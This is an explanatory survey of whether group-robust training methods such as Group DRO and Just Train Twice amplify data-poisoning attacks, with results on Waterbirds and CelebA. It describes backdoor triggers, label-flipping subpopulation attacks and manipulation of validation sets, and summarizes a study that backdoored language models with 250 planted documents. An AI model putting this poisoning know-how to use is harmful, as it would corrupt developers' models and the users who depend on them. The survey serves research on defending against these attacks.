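# Whether group-robust training can be attacked through manipulated training data

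## Minority groups, spurious correlations and poisoned training data

A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It can be right about nearly all inputs and still fail on much of a small group. Group-robust training is any method designed to raise accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Many of these methods give extra weight to training examples that a first model gets wrong. Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of training data to make the finished model misbehave. The first model may get the poisoned examples wrong too, and a method that cannot tell them apart from examples of a neglected group may then strengthen the attack while it helps the group. Most experiments on this possibility use a few public benchmark datasets, and most of the numbers come from two of them.

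### Groups and worst-group accuracy

The usual example is Waterbirds, a set of composite bird photographs that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) and land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The classifier has to name the type of bird, so the background should be irrelevant, but in the training set 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

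The background thus predicts the label in the training data without determining it, so the correlation between them is spurious. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is not part of the task's intended solution, and says a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. This definition depends on the task, so the same background pixels could be a legitimate feature for classifying habitats.

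A group consists of all examples that share a class label and a value of a second attribute. In Waterbirds the second attribute is the background, and the two labels and two backgrounds give four groups. The table below shows how many of the 4,795 training images belong to each group and the test accuracy that *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports for an ordinarily trained model.

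| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |

A minority group is one with far fewer training examples than the average group. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed this definition in *Like Oil and Water*, the main study of the conflict between group robustness and poisoning, because they found no formal one in earlier work. The definition sets no exact threshold, but the minority groups in Waterbirds are clear. The average group there has about 1,200 images, so the groups of 184 and 56 qualify, while waterbirds on water, only slightly below the average, do not.

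Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over all n training examples:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here ℓ measures how badly the model does on input xᵢ with label yᵢ. Every example has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of the terms in the sum. A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on every image in both minority groups. Nothing in the images and labels rules that solution out, and training tends to favour it if the background is easier to learn than the shape of a bird.

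Large neural networks can also memorize the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way, with default settings, and it classified every Waterbirds training image correctly, including all 56 in the smallest group. On test images, its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%, so it had learned little from those 56 images that carried over to new photographs.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) makes such failures visible. To obtain it, a researcher computes test accuracy separately for each group and takes the lowest value, which in the table is 72.6%. The average hides the problem, as a short calculation with the training shares as weights shows:

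0.730 × 99.3% + 0.220 × 96.3% + 0.038 × 73.3% + 0.012 × 72.6% ≈ 97.3%

If the model had misclassified every waterbird on land, its average accuracy would still have been about 96.5%. The two studies cited here report the same average accuracy for ordinary training, 97.3%, but worst-group accuracies of 60.0% and 72.6%. Different training settings probably explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues, who report the 72.6%, chose their settings, including when to stop training, by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, whereas the 60.0% comes from a model trained to convergence with default settings.

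The calculation weights each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, a convention that matters when comparing papers. In the Waterbirds test set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, because a test set with the training proportions would contain too few minority images for a reliable estimate. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used the training shares as weights when they reported an average, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a recent paper on correcting shortcuts, does the same. If every test image counted equally, the model in the table would score roughly 86% instead of 97.3%.

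The second dataset, CelebA, contains 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The classifier must sort them into blond and not blond, and the second attribute is gender, recorded as male or female. The minority group is blond men. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports 1,387 of them (0.9% of the training set), compared with 22,880 blond women, 66,874 non-blond men and 71,629 non-blond women.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is wider on CelebA than on Waterbirds. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training gave an accuracy of 95.6% on average but 47.2% for blond men. The test set has only 180 photographs of blond men, so each one changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point, and small differences in worst-group accuracy on CelebA deserve some caution.

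Both datasets include a group label for each example. Outside benchmarks, group labels are often missing because they are expensive to collect or because of privacy restrictions. Many group-robust methods therefore include an identification step that uses a model's behaviour to guess which examples belong to minority groups.

### What an attacker can change, and to what end

A poisoned example is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists data poisoning among the sources of spurious correlations, as a way to deliberately plant a pattern that does not exist in the world.

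Attacks differ in what the attacker controls. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds examples and chooses both their content and their labels, so a photograph of a landbird can enter the training set labeled as a waterbird. In a more limited version, the attacker can only change the labels of existing examples. In a clean-label attack, the attacker makes small changes to the inputs and the labels stay correct, so checking images against their labels would not reveal the attack. Dirty labels can look identical in the data to label noise, meaning wrong labels that no attacker chose.

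Attacks also differ in their aim. A backdoor attack teaches the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern is present. A subpopulation attack is meant to lower accuracy on one chosen group, which need not be small. A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify a few particular test items without otherwise changing its behavior. Some attackers want to reduce overall accuracy, but little of the research on group robustness concerns this aim.

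The experiments of Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues on Waterbirds include one attack with each of the first three aims:

- For the backdoor they took photographs of landbirds on land, put a white square of 25 by 25 pixels near the bottom right corner, and labelled the results as waterbirds.
- For the subpopulation attack they again labelled landbirds as waterbirds, this time without a trigger.
- For the targeted attack they used a clean-label technique known as gradient matching. It makes small changes to correctly labelled images, here waterbirds on land, chosen so that training on them pushes the model towards misclassifying specific test images, here five landbirds.

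The poisoned images in the backdoor attack are labelled "waterbird" and have a land background, the same combination that defines the smallest legitimate group. The attacker in these experiments also knows which groups are easiest to learn and picks the source images accordingly, an assumption that favours the attack.

In the main experiments, the poisoning rate, or the share of the training set that is poisoned, was 1% for the backdoor and targeted attacks and 2% for the subpopulation attack. At 1%, an attacker needs about 48 poisoned images on Waterbirds, slightly fewer than the 56 training images of waterbirds on land. On CelebA the attacker needs more than 1,600, which is more than the number of blond men in the training set.

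Attack success rate (ASR) is how often the attacker gets the intended result, and it is measured differently for each type of attack. For a backdoor, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues count the test images that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and incorrectly with it. For the targeted attack, they count the chosen test items that the model gets wrong. For the subpopulation attack, they take the relative fall in accuracy on the chosen group compared with a model trained on clean data, which is negative if accuracy rises. Success rates can therefore be compared within one type of attack but hardly across types. A rate of 20% may mean that a trigger works on a fifth of the test images, that the model misclassified one of five target birds in a single training run, or that accuracy on a whole group fell by a fifth.

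### How practical poisoning is

Anyone who trains on data from the public web or from outside contractors gives strangers some chance to insert examples. The largest recent experiment on how many examples an attacker needs used language models rather than image classifiers. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025 as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model is an impractical amount. This experiment instead kept the number of planted documents constant as the models and their training sets grew.

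They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In smaller experiments on fine-tuning, when developers adapt a trained model to a particular use, the attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data.

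A very low poisoning rate is therefore weak evidence of safety, at least for backdoors in language models. The result does not transfer directly to bird photographs. Making a model produce gibberish after a trigger is a crude goal, and in a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also did not study methods that give some examples more weight than others, under which the influence of poisoned examples on the model can be out of proportion to their number in the dataset.

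### Two questions for the evidence

An experiment with group-robust training on poisoned data can test whether the gain in worst-group accuracy survives, and whether the method makes an attack succeed that would fail under ordinary training. The first question requires the worst-group accuracy of a group-robust model and an ordinarily trained model, both trained on the same poisoned data, and preferably also the group-robust model's result on clean data. The second requires comparing the attack success rates of the two models trained on poisoned data.

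The two questions can have different answers. Researchers measure worst-group accuracy on images that contain no trigger, so a model may show the full gain and still have a working backdoor. In a subpopulation attack the two questions partly overlap, because the attacked group may become the one with the lowest accuracy.

The size of the reported effect also depends on the baseline. The most striking figure in *Like Oil and Water* is a rise in attack success from 0% to over 97% with Just Train Twice, a method that trains one model, collects the examples it misclassifies, and trains a second model on a dataset with many extra copies of them. Giving selected examples more weight, by copying them or multiplying their loss, is called amplification. The 0% comes from a version of the same method that Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prevented from amplifying any poisoned example. The comparison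 therefore isolates the effect of amplifying the poison, which they set out to measure.

It does not show what someone would risk by switching from ordinary training to Just Train Twice. The restricted version still makes many copies of other examples, so the poisoned ones make up a smaller share of the second model's training data than they would under ordinary training. An attack that fails against the restricted version might well succeed against an ordinarily trained model. For the subpopulation attack, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues included ordinary training as a baseline, and those less prominent results bear more directly on the risk of switching.

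## How group-robust training gives some examples more weight

Group-robust methods differ mainly in how they assign examples to groups. Some use group labels in the data, and others infer the groups from the behaviour of a first model. With group labels, a planted example gains weight only if it belongs to a small group or one on which the model performs poorly. When the groups are inferred, the example may only need to appear difficult for the first model, and the attacker needs no access to group labels.

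### Methods that use group labels

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, replaces the average loss of ordinary training with the loss of the worst group:

minimize over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g. Because this comparison uses only each group's average, the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land.

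Sagawa and colleagues made the objective practical for large neural networks by giving each group a weight q_g. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and the objective becomes

minimize over θ: max_q Σ q_g · L_g(θ)

Both versions have the same solution, since the least favourable choice of weights puts everything on the worst group. Training then alternates between two updates:

1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss_g), where η is a small step size, and divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
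2. Adjust the model's parameters as in ordinary training, except that each example's influence is proportional to the weight of its group.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 1.0 and 0.5, with η = 0.01. Each step multiplies the ratio of the higher-loss group's weight to the other group's weight by exp(0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 1.005. The ratio is about 1.6 after 100 steps and exp(5), or about 148, after 1,000 steps, when the higher-loss group holds 99.3% of the total weight.

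In real training, the harder group's loss falls as training puts more weight on that group, and once it drops below the other group's loss, the weight starts to move back. An older algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings, so they update the weights gradually instead. They also proved that for convex losses, the distance from the best solution shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Neural network losses are not convex, so the proof does not cover the bird and face experiments.

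Group DRO can work only while the groups have different training losses. A large network that memorizes its training set has a loss near zero in every group, so Group DRO has no basis for giving one group more weight than another. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA to convergence with default settings, Group DRO and ordinary training both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. When they stopped both after a single pass through the data, Group DRO reached 88.3% and ordinary training 25.0%. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values had a similar effect, with 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ordinary training.

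Even with the strong penalty, the Waterbirds model's accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points between training and test images in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. This inflates the loss most for small groups, so training gives them more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. The correction depends only on a group's size, so a small group gets more weight whatever examples it contains.

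Group balancing is a simpler method in which the developer samples equally often from every group or, equivalently, multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's share of the data. On Waterbirds, each of the four groups then supplies a quarter of the training signal, so a waterbird on land counts about 21 times as much as under ordinary training, and a landbird on land about a third as much.

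These weights do not react to the model's losses, which can be a disadvantage. Sagawa and colleagues tested balancing on MultiNLI, a language dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy in the worst group was 64.8% with balancing, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with Group DRO. The balanced model fitted the rarest group's training examples extremely well but fitted the other groups less well. They also constructed an example with a non-convex loss and two data points in which every fixed weighting gives a worst-case loss of 1.0, while the Group DRO solution gives 0.6.

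Group labels limit what an attacker can gain, but they do not separate planted examples from real ones. In the backdoor attack on Waterbirds, 48 landbirds on land are labelled as waterbirds. Assigning groups by class label and background puts all 48 with the waterbirds on land, bringing that group to 104 images. Group balancing gives each of the four groups a quarter of the training signal, so the planted images' share rises from 1% to about 11.5% (48/104 of a quarter). Group DRO could raise that share further, because a group whose labels contradict its pictures keeps a high loss and so keeps gaining weight. This weakness also matters for ordinary label noise. If the planted images had been grouped with the landbirds on land, balancing would have cut their influence to a third.

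Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last method in this family, starts from an ordinarily trained network and changes only the final layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and the final layer combines those features into a decision. Delzer and Bender (2026), who tested DFR in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that it assumes the earlier layers have learned useful features, such as the shape of the bird, but the final layer relies too heavily on the background. DFR therefore freezes the earlier layers and retrains the final one on a small set in which every group has the same number of examples.

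The balanced set should preferably consist of images that the network has not seen. DFR got results similar to those of Group DRO using a set a quarter of the size of the training data. But the smallest group limits the size of the set, so a balanced set taken from the Waterbirds training images could contain at most 56 images per group, or 224 in total.

Because the last layer is retrained on so few images, each one has a large effect on it. If the developer draws the balanced set from a poisoned training set, planted images can make up 11.5% of it, the same share as under group balancing. If the balanced set comes from a separate, carefully checked collection, the attacker has to plant images in that collection to influence the retraining. The poisoned training data still shapes the frozen layers, which may have learned to detect a trigger.

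### Methods that guess the groups

Just Train Twice needs no group labels for its training data. It relies on the tendency of a briefly trained model to learn the easy pattern first and get the exceptions wrong. Liu and colleagues lay out the procedure in four steps:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way, but stop after a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies. They form the error set, E.
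3. Build a new training set with λ copies of every example in E and one copy of every other example.
4. Train the final model on this set in the ordinary way.

The final model minimizes

λ · Σ_{i in E} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + Σ_{i not in E} ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

With λ = 1, the method is ordinary training. The stopping point in the first step matters because a model that trains for too long memorizes the exceptions and leaves the error set almost empty. On Waterbirds, the final model did well when the first model had trained for 40 to 60 passes and worse outside that range.

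The error set only roughly matches the minority groups. On Waterbirds, it contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%), but those 49 images made up only 19.1% of the set. The other shares that Liu and colleagues report imply that the set held about 260 images. Roughly 70 were landbirds on water, and more than half were waterbirds on water, a group whose background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model misclassified these because waterbirds on either background are uncommon in the data.

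Those apparent mistakes improved worst-group accuracy, which fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed all the waterbirds on water from the error set. It fell only to 86% when they instead replaced every image in the set with a random one from the same group. The benefit therefore comes almost entirely from the mix of groups in the error set rather than the particular images.

With λ = 20, a value chosen for illustration, the 260 images become 5,200 entries in the new training set, alongside about 4,500 images that appear once. The share of waterbirds on land rises from 1.2% to about 10%. If the 48 planted images are added and the first model misclassifies them all, their share rises from 1% to about 9%, almost as much as the share of waterbirds on land, the group the method is supposed to help. This assumption is close to what Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues observed on Waterbirds,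 where the first model misclassified at least 98% of the planted images.

Two related methods change which examples get extra weight during training. One of them, CVaR DRO (conditional value at risk), minimizes the average loss over the fraction α of training examples with the highest current loss. In the best setting that Liu and colleagues found for the Waterbirds dataset, α was 0.2, so the method used the fifth of the examples with the highest loss. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of that fifth, depending on the stage of training, and at times as few as 20% of all waterbirds on land got extra weight.

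Learning from Failure trains two models side by side. The first uses a loss that favours examples it already finds easy, which pushes it towards the shortcut. The second gives each example a weight equal to

loss under the first model / (loss under the first model + loss under the second model)

An example with a loss of 2.0 under the first model and 0.1 under the second gets a weight of 0.95, while one with losses of 0.1 and 0.7 gets 0.125. Examples that contradict the shortcut therefore get more weight, and so would a planted image that the first model cannot fit.

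Liu and colleagues found that Just Train Twice also does worse when its error set keeps changing. Updating the set every 10 or 20 passes lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 77.1% and 72.1%, while updating it every 50 passes gave 88.6%. A fixed set therefore seems to help on clean data, but if some of the data is poisoned, a planted example in the set keeps all its copies until the end of training, whereas under CVaR DRO it would lose its extra weight once the model had learned it.

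GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues proposed in 2020, looks for groups in the first model's internal representations instead of in its errors. It trains an ordinary model and records the representation of every training image, which is the list of numbers the network computes before its final decision. It then clusters similar representations within each class and applies Group DRO with the clusters as groups. If the network represents backgrounds strongly, waterbirds on land should form their own small cluster within the waterbird class.

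To benefit from GEORGE, an attacker needs images whose representations fall into a small or difficult cluster, but the first model does not have to misclassify them. The planted images from the backdoor attack are obvious candidates because they look unlike most of the waterbird class.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the idea of DFR with a guess about the groups. The developer trains an ordinary model on most of the training data and sets the rest aside. For each example set aside, the model gives a probability p to the correct label. AFR then retrains only the last layer on those examples, with weights that, within a class, are proportional to

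exp(−γp)

The constant γ controls how much extra weight the method gives difficult examples. With γ = 5, an example whose dataset label the model gives a probability p of 0.1 gets about 55 times the weight of one with p = 0.9. The method uses the dataset label even if it is wrong, so a landbird with a planted "waterbird" label may well get a low p and hence a high weight, if it is among the examples set aside.

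Other methods retrain the last layer on examples about which models disagree. LaBonte and colleagues proposed comparing a fully trained model with an earlier version of itself, or comparing its normal predictions with those it makes under dropout, which switches off a random part of the network. Examples on which the two predictions differ are more likely to come from a minority group. Checking for disagreement requires no class label, so an image that the models have not trained on can be selected only because of its content, not because of a false label. If a mislabeled image is selected, however, the last layer is retrained on its false label.

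### The inputs an attacker would have to corrupt

The table lists, for each method, where the extra weight goes and what an attacker would have to change to claim it.

| Method | What receives extra weight | Input to corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Group balancing | Examples in small groups | Class labels or group labels of training examples |
| Group DRO | Groups with a high loss | Class labels or group labels of training examples |
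| DFR | Every example in the balanced set, through its small size | The balanced set |
| Just Train Twice | Examples that the first model misclassifies | Training images and their class labels |
| CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure | Examples with a high loss | Training images and their class labels |
| GEORGE | Small or difficult clusters within a class | Training images and their class labels |
| AFR | Examples with a low probability for their label | Images and class labels in the part set aside |
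| Disagreement methods | Examples on which two predictions differ | Images in the retraining set, and their class labels |

Attacks on Just Train Twice, CVaR DRO, Learning from Failure and GEORGE require the least access, because the attacker only has to contribute labelled images to the training set. With AFR, the developer is helped a little if a fifth of the data is set aside at random, because only about 10 of 48 planted images will be in that fifth, although they will make up the same share of it as of the full dataset.

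With nearly all of these methods, developers use a validation set to choose settings such as the stopping point and λ. They normally choose the settings that give the highest worst-group accuracy on that set. Measuring this accuracy requires group labels, so methods that are said to work without group labels usually still need them for validation.

When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. That of Learning from Failure fell to 44.1% and 24.4%. An attacker who could make a validation set misleading might therefore cancel the benefit of these methods without touching the training data. An attacker who planted matching examples in the training and validation sets could steer the developer towards settings that make the poison more effective, such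 as a higher λ, because a model that had learned the false labels would score better on the corrupted group.

A small validation set makes model selection easier to manipulate. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues cut the set to 119 images, so a developer might reasonably use a set that small. With half as many images, the result fell to 76.0%. A set of 119 images is quick to check by hand, but a few false labels in its smallest group could change which model the developer selects.

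### Results on clean data

The scores that made these methods well known date from 2019 to 2021. The figures below are worst-group accuracies from Liu and colleagues, except the group balancing row, which comes from Sagawa and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels for training data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 64.4% |
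| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group balancing | Yes | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% |

Just Train Twice closed much of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO but lowered average accuracy, which fell from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. The conditions were favourable because the networks had been pretrained on a large general image collection, the CelebA training set included 1,387 images of blond men, and the validation sets contained enough minority examples to choose good settings.

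Delzer and Bender tested DFR and Group DRO under much harsher conditions in 2026. They ran nine tests on five image collections, using two versions of four of them. In eight tests, the training set had 800 images, with 8 in each minority group, and the validation set had 200, with 2 in each minority group. The networks were small and started from random parameters. They call these datasets "poisoned" because they built a strong spurious correlation into them, but no attacker was involved.

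The datasets were Squares (artificial images where background brightness is the shortcut), two tasks based on CelebA, Camelyon17 (tissue samples whose colour depends on the hospital) and Follicles (microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size is the shortcut). Both classes have a minority group in the symmetric versions, but only one does in the asymmetric versions. The table gives worst-group accuracy with correct group labels.

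| Test | Before correction | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| CelebA smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% |
| CelebA smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% |
| CelebA blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| CelebA blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% |
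| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

Each method improved accuracy on the worst group in eight of the nine tests, but the size of the gain varied widely. The asymmetric blond test is closest to the usual CelebA task, since blond men are the minority. Group DRO scored 43.0% on it, compared with 88.9% on the full dataset. Of the 165 blond men in the test set, DFR classified two more correctly than the uncorrected model did, and Group DRO classified four more.

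The experiment put both Group DRO and DFR at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to models that had already finished ordinary training, so that all methods were treated alike, although developers normally use it from the start. They also took DFR's balanced set from the training images instead of from new ones, which left it with 32 images in eight of the tests. In most cases the model already classified all 32 correctly, so their loss was close to zero and retraining had little to correct. The exception was Follicles, where the balanced set had 93 images per group, the model initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, and DFR raised worst-group accuracy by more than 22 percentage points.

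Chance also played a large part, because Delzer and Bender had to choose between models using only two validation images per minority group. They chose by average accuracy across groups, not by worst-group accuracy. On the symmetric smiling test, Group DRO scored 4.8% with correct group labels but 40.8% with labels from an automatic clustering tool, even though only 20% of the images that the tool assigned to one of the two minority groups belonged there. Worse labels are unlikely to have improved the score. More plausibly, two images were too few to identify the better model.

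The best method overall, counterfactual knowledge distillation, takes a different approach. It generates altered copies of images, for example with a different background, and adds to the training set those that reveal a shortcut. It had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine tests. It needs no group labels, but a person or another model must judge the altered images. In this experiment, a model trained on balanced data judged them.

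The 2026 results suggest that Group DRO and DFR need more than a handful of minority examples to work reliably. A few planted examples would also have the most effect on a developer with only eight real examples of a group. The 2026 results do not overturn the older ones, since the amount of data differs so much. Delzer and Bender did not test Just Train Twice, GEORGE or AFR, so the 2021 scores remain the main point of comparison for Just Train Twice.

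## What poisoned data does to group-robust training in experiments

### How easily an attacker can corrupt a small group

An attacker can corrupt a large share of a small group while poisoning very little of the whole dataset. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, trained a neural network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound clips recorded at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars account for 84% of the clips and trucks for 2.7%. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars corrupts 0.5% of the data but about 26% of the roughly 182 trucks in the training set. Over three runs, the models trained on this data mistook 95.7% of the test trucks for cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

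Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such an attack, since getting every truck wrong would lower it by at most 2.7 percentage points. Dahme also tried a backdoor, stamping a small white square on the relabelled trucks' spectrograms (the pictures of sound that the network takes as input). The model mistook 94.87% of trucks for cars whether or not the square was present. The square made no difference because so many trucks had false labels.

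Some figures in this single-author preprint are inconsistent. At a poisoning rate of 2%, Dahme reports relabelling 192 trucks, which is more than the training set contains. Dahme also states that the clean model mistook almost no trucks for cars. If so, misclassifying nearly all of them after poisoning should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the reported accuracy did not change. The clean model may have been worse at recognising trucks than Dahme suggests. These problems do not affect the 26%, which comes from simple counting, but they make the success rate less reliable.

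Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, studied backdoors in imbalanced data. They put a trigger on images from small classes, relabelled them as the largest class, and varied how many times larger the largest class was than the smallest. Imbalance helped the attacker on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a medium-strength trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the attack's success rate rose from 39.2% on balanced data to 99.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's existing bias towards the largest class.

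Imbalance increases the attack's success rate much less when the attack already works well. With a stronger trigger, the success rate on MNIST was 90.5% on balanced data and 100% at an imbalance ratio of 200. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, it was at least 99.7% at every ratio, so imbalance could hardly increase it.

Lin and colleagues also tested logit adjustment, which corrects a model's class scores for how common each class is. At a ratio of 200 on CIFAR-10, it lowered the backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 94.3%, so correcting for imbalance does not always help an attacker. The poisoned images in this test carried the label of the largest class, whose advantage the adjustment reduces. In the Waterbirds backdoor attack, the poisoned images have a land background and the waterbird label, the combination that group-robust training is supposed to strengthen.

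A small group can also be surprisingly hard to damage. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) ran 1,626 subpopulation attacks on ordinarily trained models, each flipping labels within one subgroup. They used Adult (a table of personal data), CivilComments (internet comments) and CelebA, where the label was gender. Even at high poisoning rates, accuracy on the smallest subgroups fell by an average of only 4 percentage points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA. They conclude that the models did not extend the false labels to new members of these subgroups.

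Model size mattered most for medium-sized subgroups. Gupta and colleagues attacked one such subgroup, 314 non-toxic comments that mention Buddhists, with two false labels for every correct one. Accuracy fell by 2 points for BERT Tiny, a very small language model, and by 82 points for the larger BERT Medium. For large subgroups, the gap between models shrank to 1 or 2 points at high poisoning rates. Averaged over subgroups, the attacks damaged the largest model 89% more than the smallest on Adult, 45% more on CivilComments and 22% more on CelebA.

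Gupta and colleagues explain the pattern with an idealized model that gives every member of a subgroup the most common label among that subgroup's training examples. An attacker who flips more than half of those labels then controls the model's predictions for the whole subgroup. A simple model cannot treat each subgroup this independently, because correctly labelled neighbours constrain its decision boundary, but a larger model can bend the boundary around the poisoned subgroup.

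A few poisoned examples can outnumber a small group's real members, but under ordinary training they may have little effect on the model's predictions for new data. Amplification could increase that effect by multiplying the examples' weight.

### Attacks on Just Train Twice and GEORGE

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues reported their main result, the rise in attack success from 0% to over 97%, at a workshop in 2023. They presented the full paper at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2024 and posted it online in April 2025. Most of their experiments use ResNet-18, an 18-layer network pretrained on a large, general collection of images. For Just Train Twice, they trained the final model on 100 copies of each selected example for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. They averaged the results of each main experiment over three runs.

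They compared three versions of every method:

- In the standard case, the method runs unchanged.
- In the ideal case, they remove all poisoned examples from the set that the method has selected, so it amplifies none of them. The poisoned examples stay in the training data as single copies.
- In the worst case, they add any poisoned examples that the method missed, so it amplifies all of them.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that Just Train Twice and GEORGE selected 98.2% to 100% of the poisoned examples and 93.4% to 96.7% of the smallest legitimate group. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice also selected 35% to 39% of the landbirds on water and about 5% of the images in the two majority groups. On Spawrious, another benchmark for spurious correlations, it selected at least 97.4% of the poison in each of three versions.

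The 100% comes from the targeted attack on Waterbirds, where the poisoned images are slightly altered photographs of waterbirds on land and so still belong to the smallest group. If the altered versions replace the originals, only about eight clean images of that group remain, so a method can hardly favour the group without also favouring the poisoned images.

The next table gives the main results for the standard and ideal cases. The poisoning rate is 2% for the subpopulation attack and 1% for the others.

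| Method | Dataset and attack | ASR, standard | ASR, ideal | WGA, standard | WGA, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds, backdoor | 20.4% | 0.5% | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds, subpopulation | 31.4% | 0.8% | 61.6% | 82.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds, targeted | 20.0% | 13.3% | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| Just Train Twice | CelebA, backdoor | 97.7% | 0.3% | 79.3% | 79.2% |
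| GEORGE | Waterbirds, backdoor | 15.8% | 0.4% | 77.3% | 79.3% |

Amplification makes a large difference to both backdoors and the subpopulation attack. The worst case adds little, because the standard methods already select nearly all the poison. For the Waterbirds backdoor, the two cases differ by about one poisoned image out of 48, and the success rates are 20.4% and 20.9%. For the subpopulation attack, they differ by about two poisoned images out of 96, but the success rate was lower in the worst case (24.0%) than in the standard case (31.4%). That gap is probably chance variation between training runs, which gives some idea of how precise the other figures are.

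### Whether the gain in worst-group accuracy survives

On CelebA, the backdoor barely changed worst-group accuracy, so a developer who checked only that metric could not have told whether the attack had worked. Just Train Twice reached 79.3% when it amplified the poison and 79.2% when it did not, close to the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues reported for clean data. However, the trigger worked on 97.7% of test images in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

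The backdoor on Waterbirds did more visible damage. Worst-group accuracy was 78.0% in the standard case and 81.4% in the ideal case, which Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compare with 86.7% on clean data. The clean-data figure comes from Liu and colleagues' experiments, so differences in training may explain part of the gap. The amplified poison also lowered overall test accuracy, from 91.0% to 86.7% for Just Train Twice and from 93.1% to 79.4% for GEORGE.

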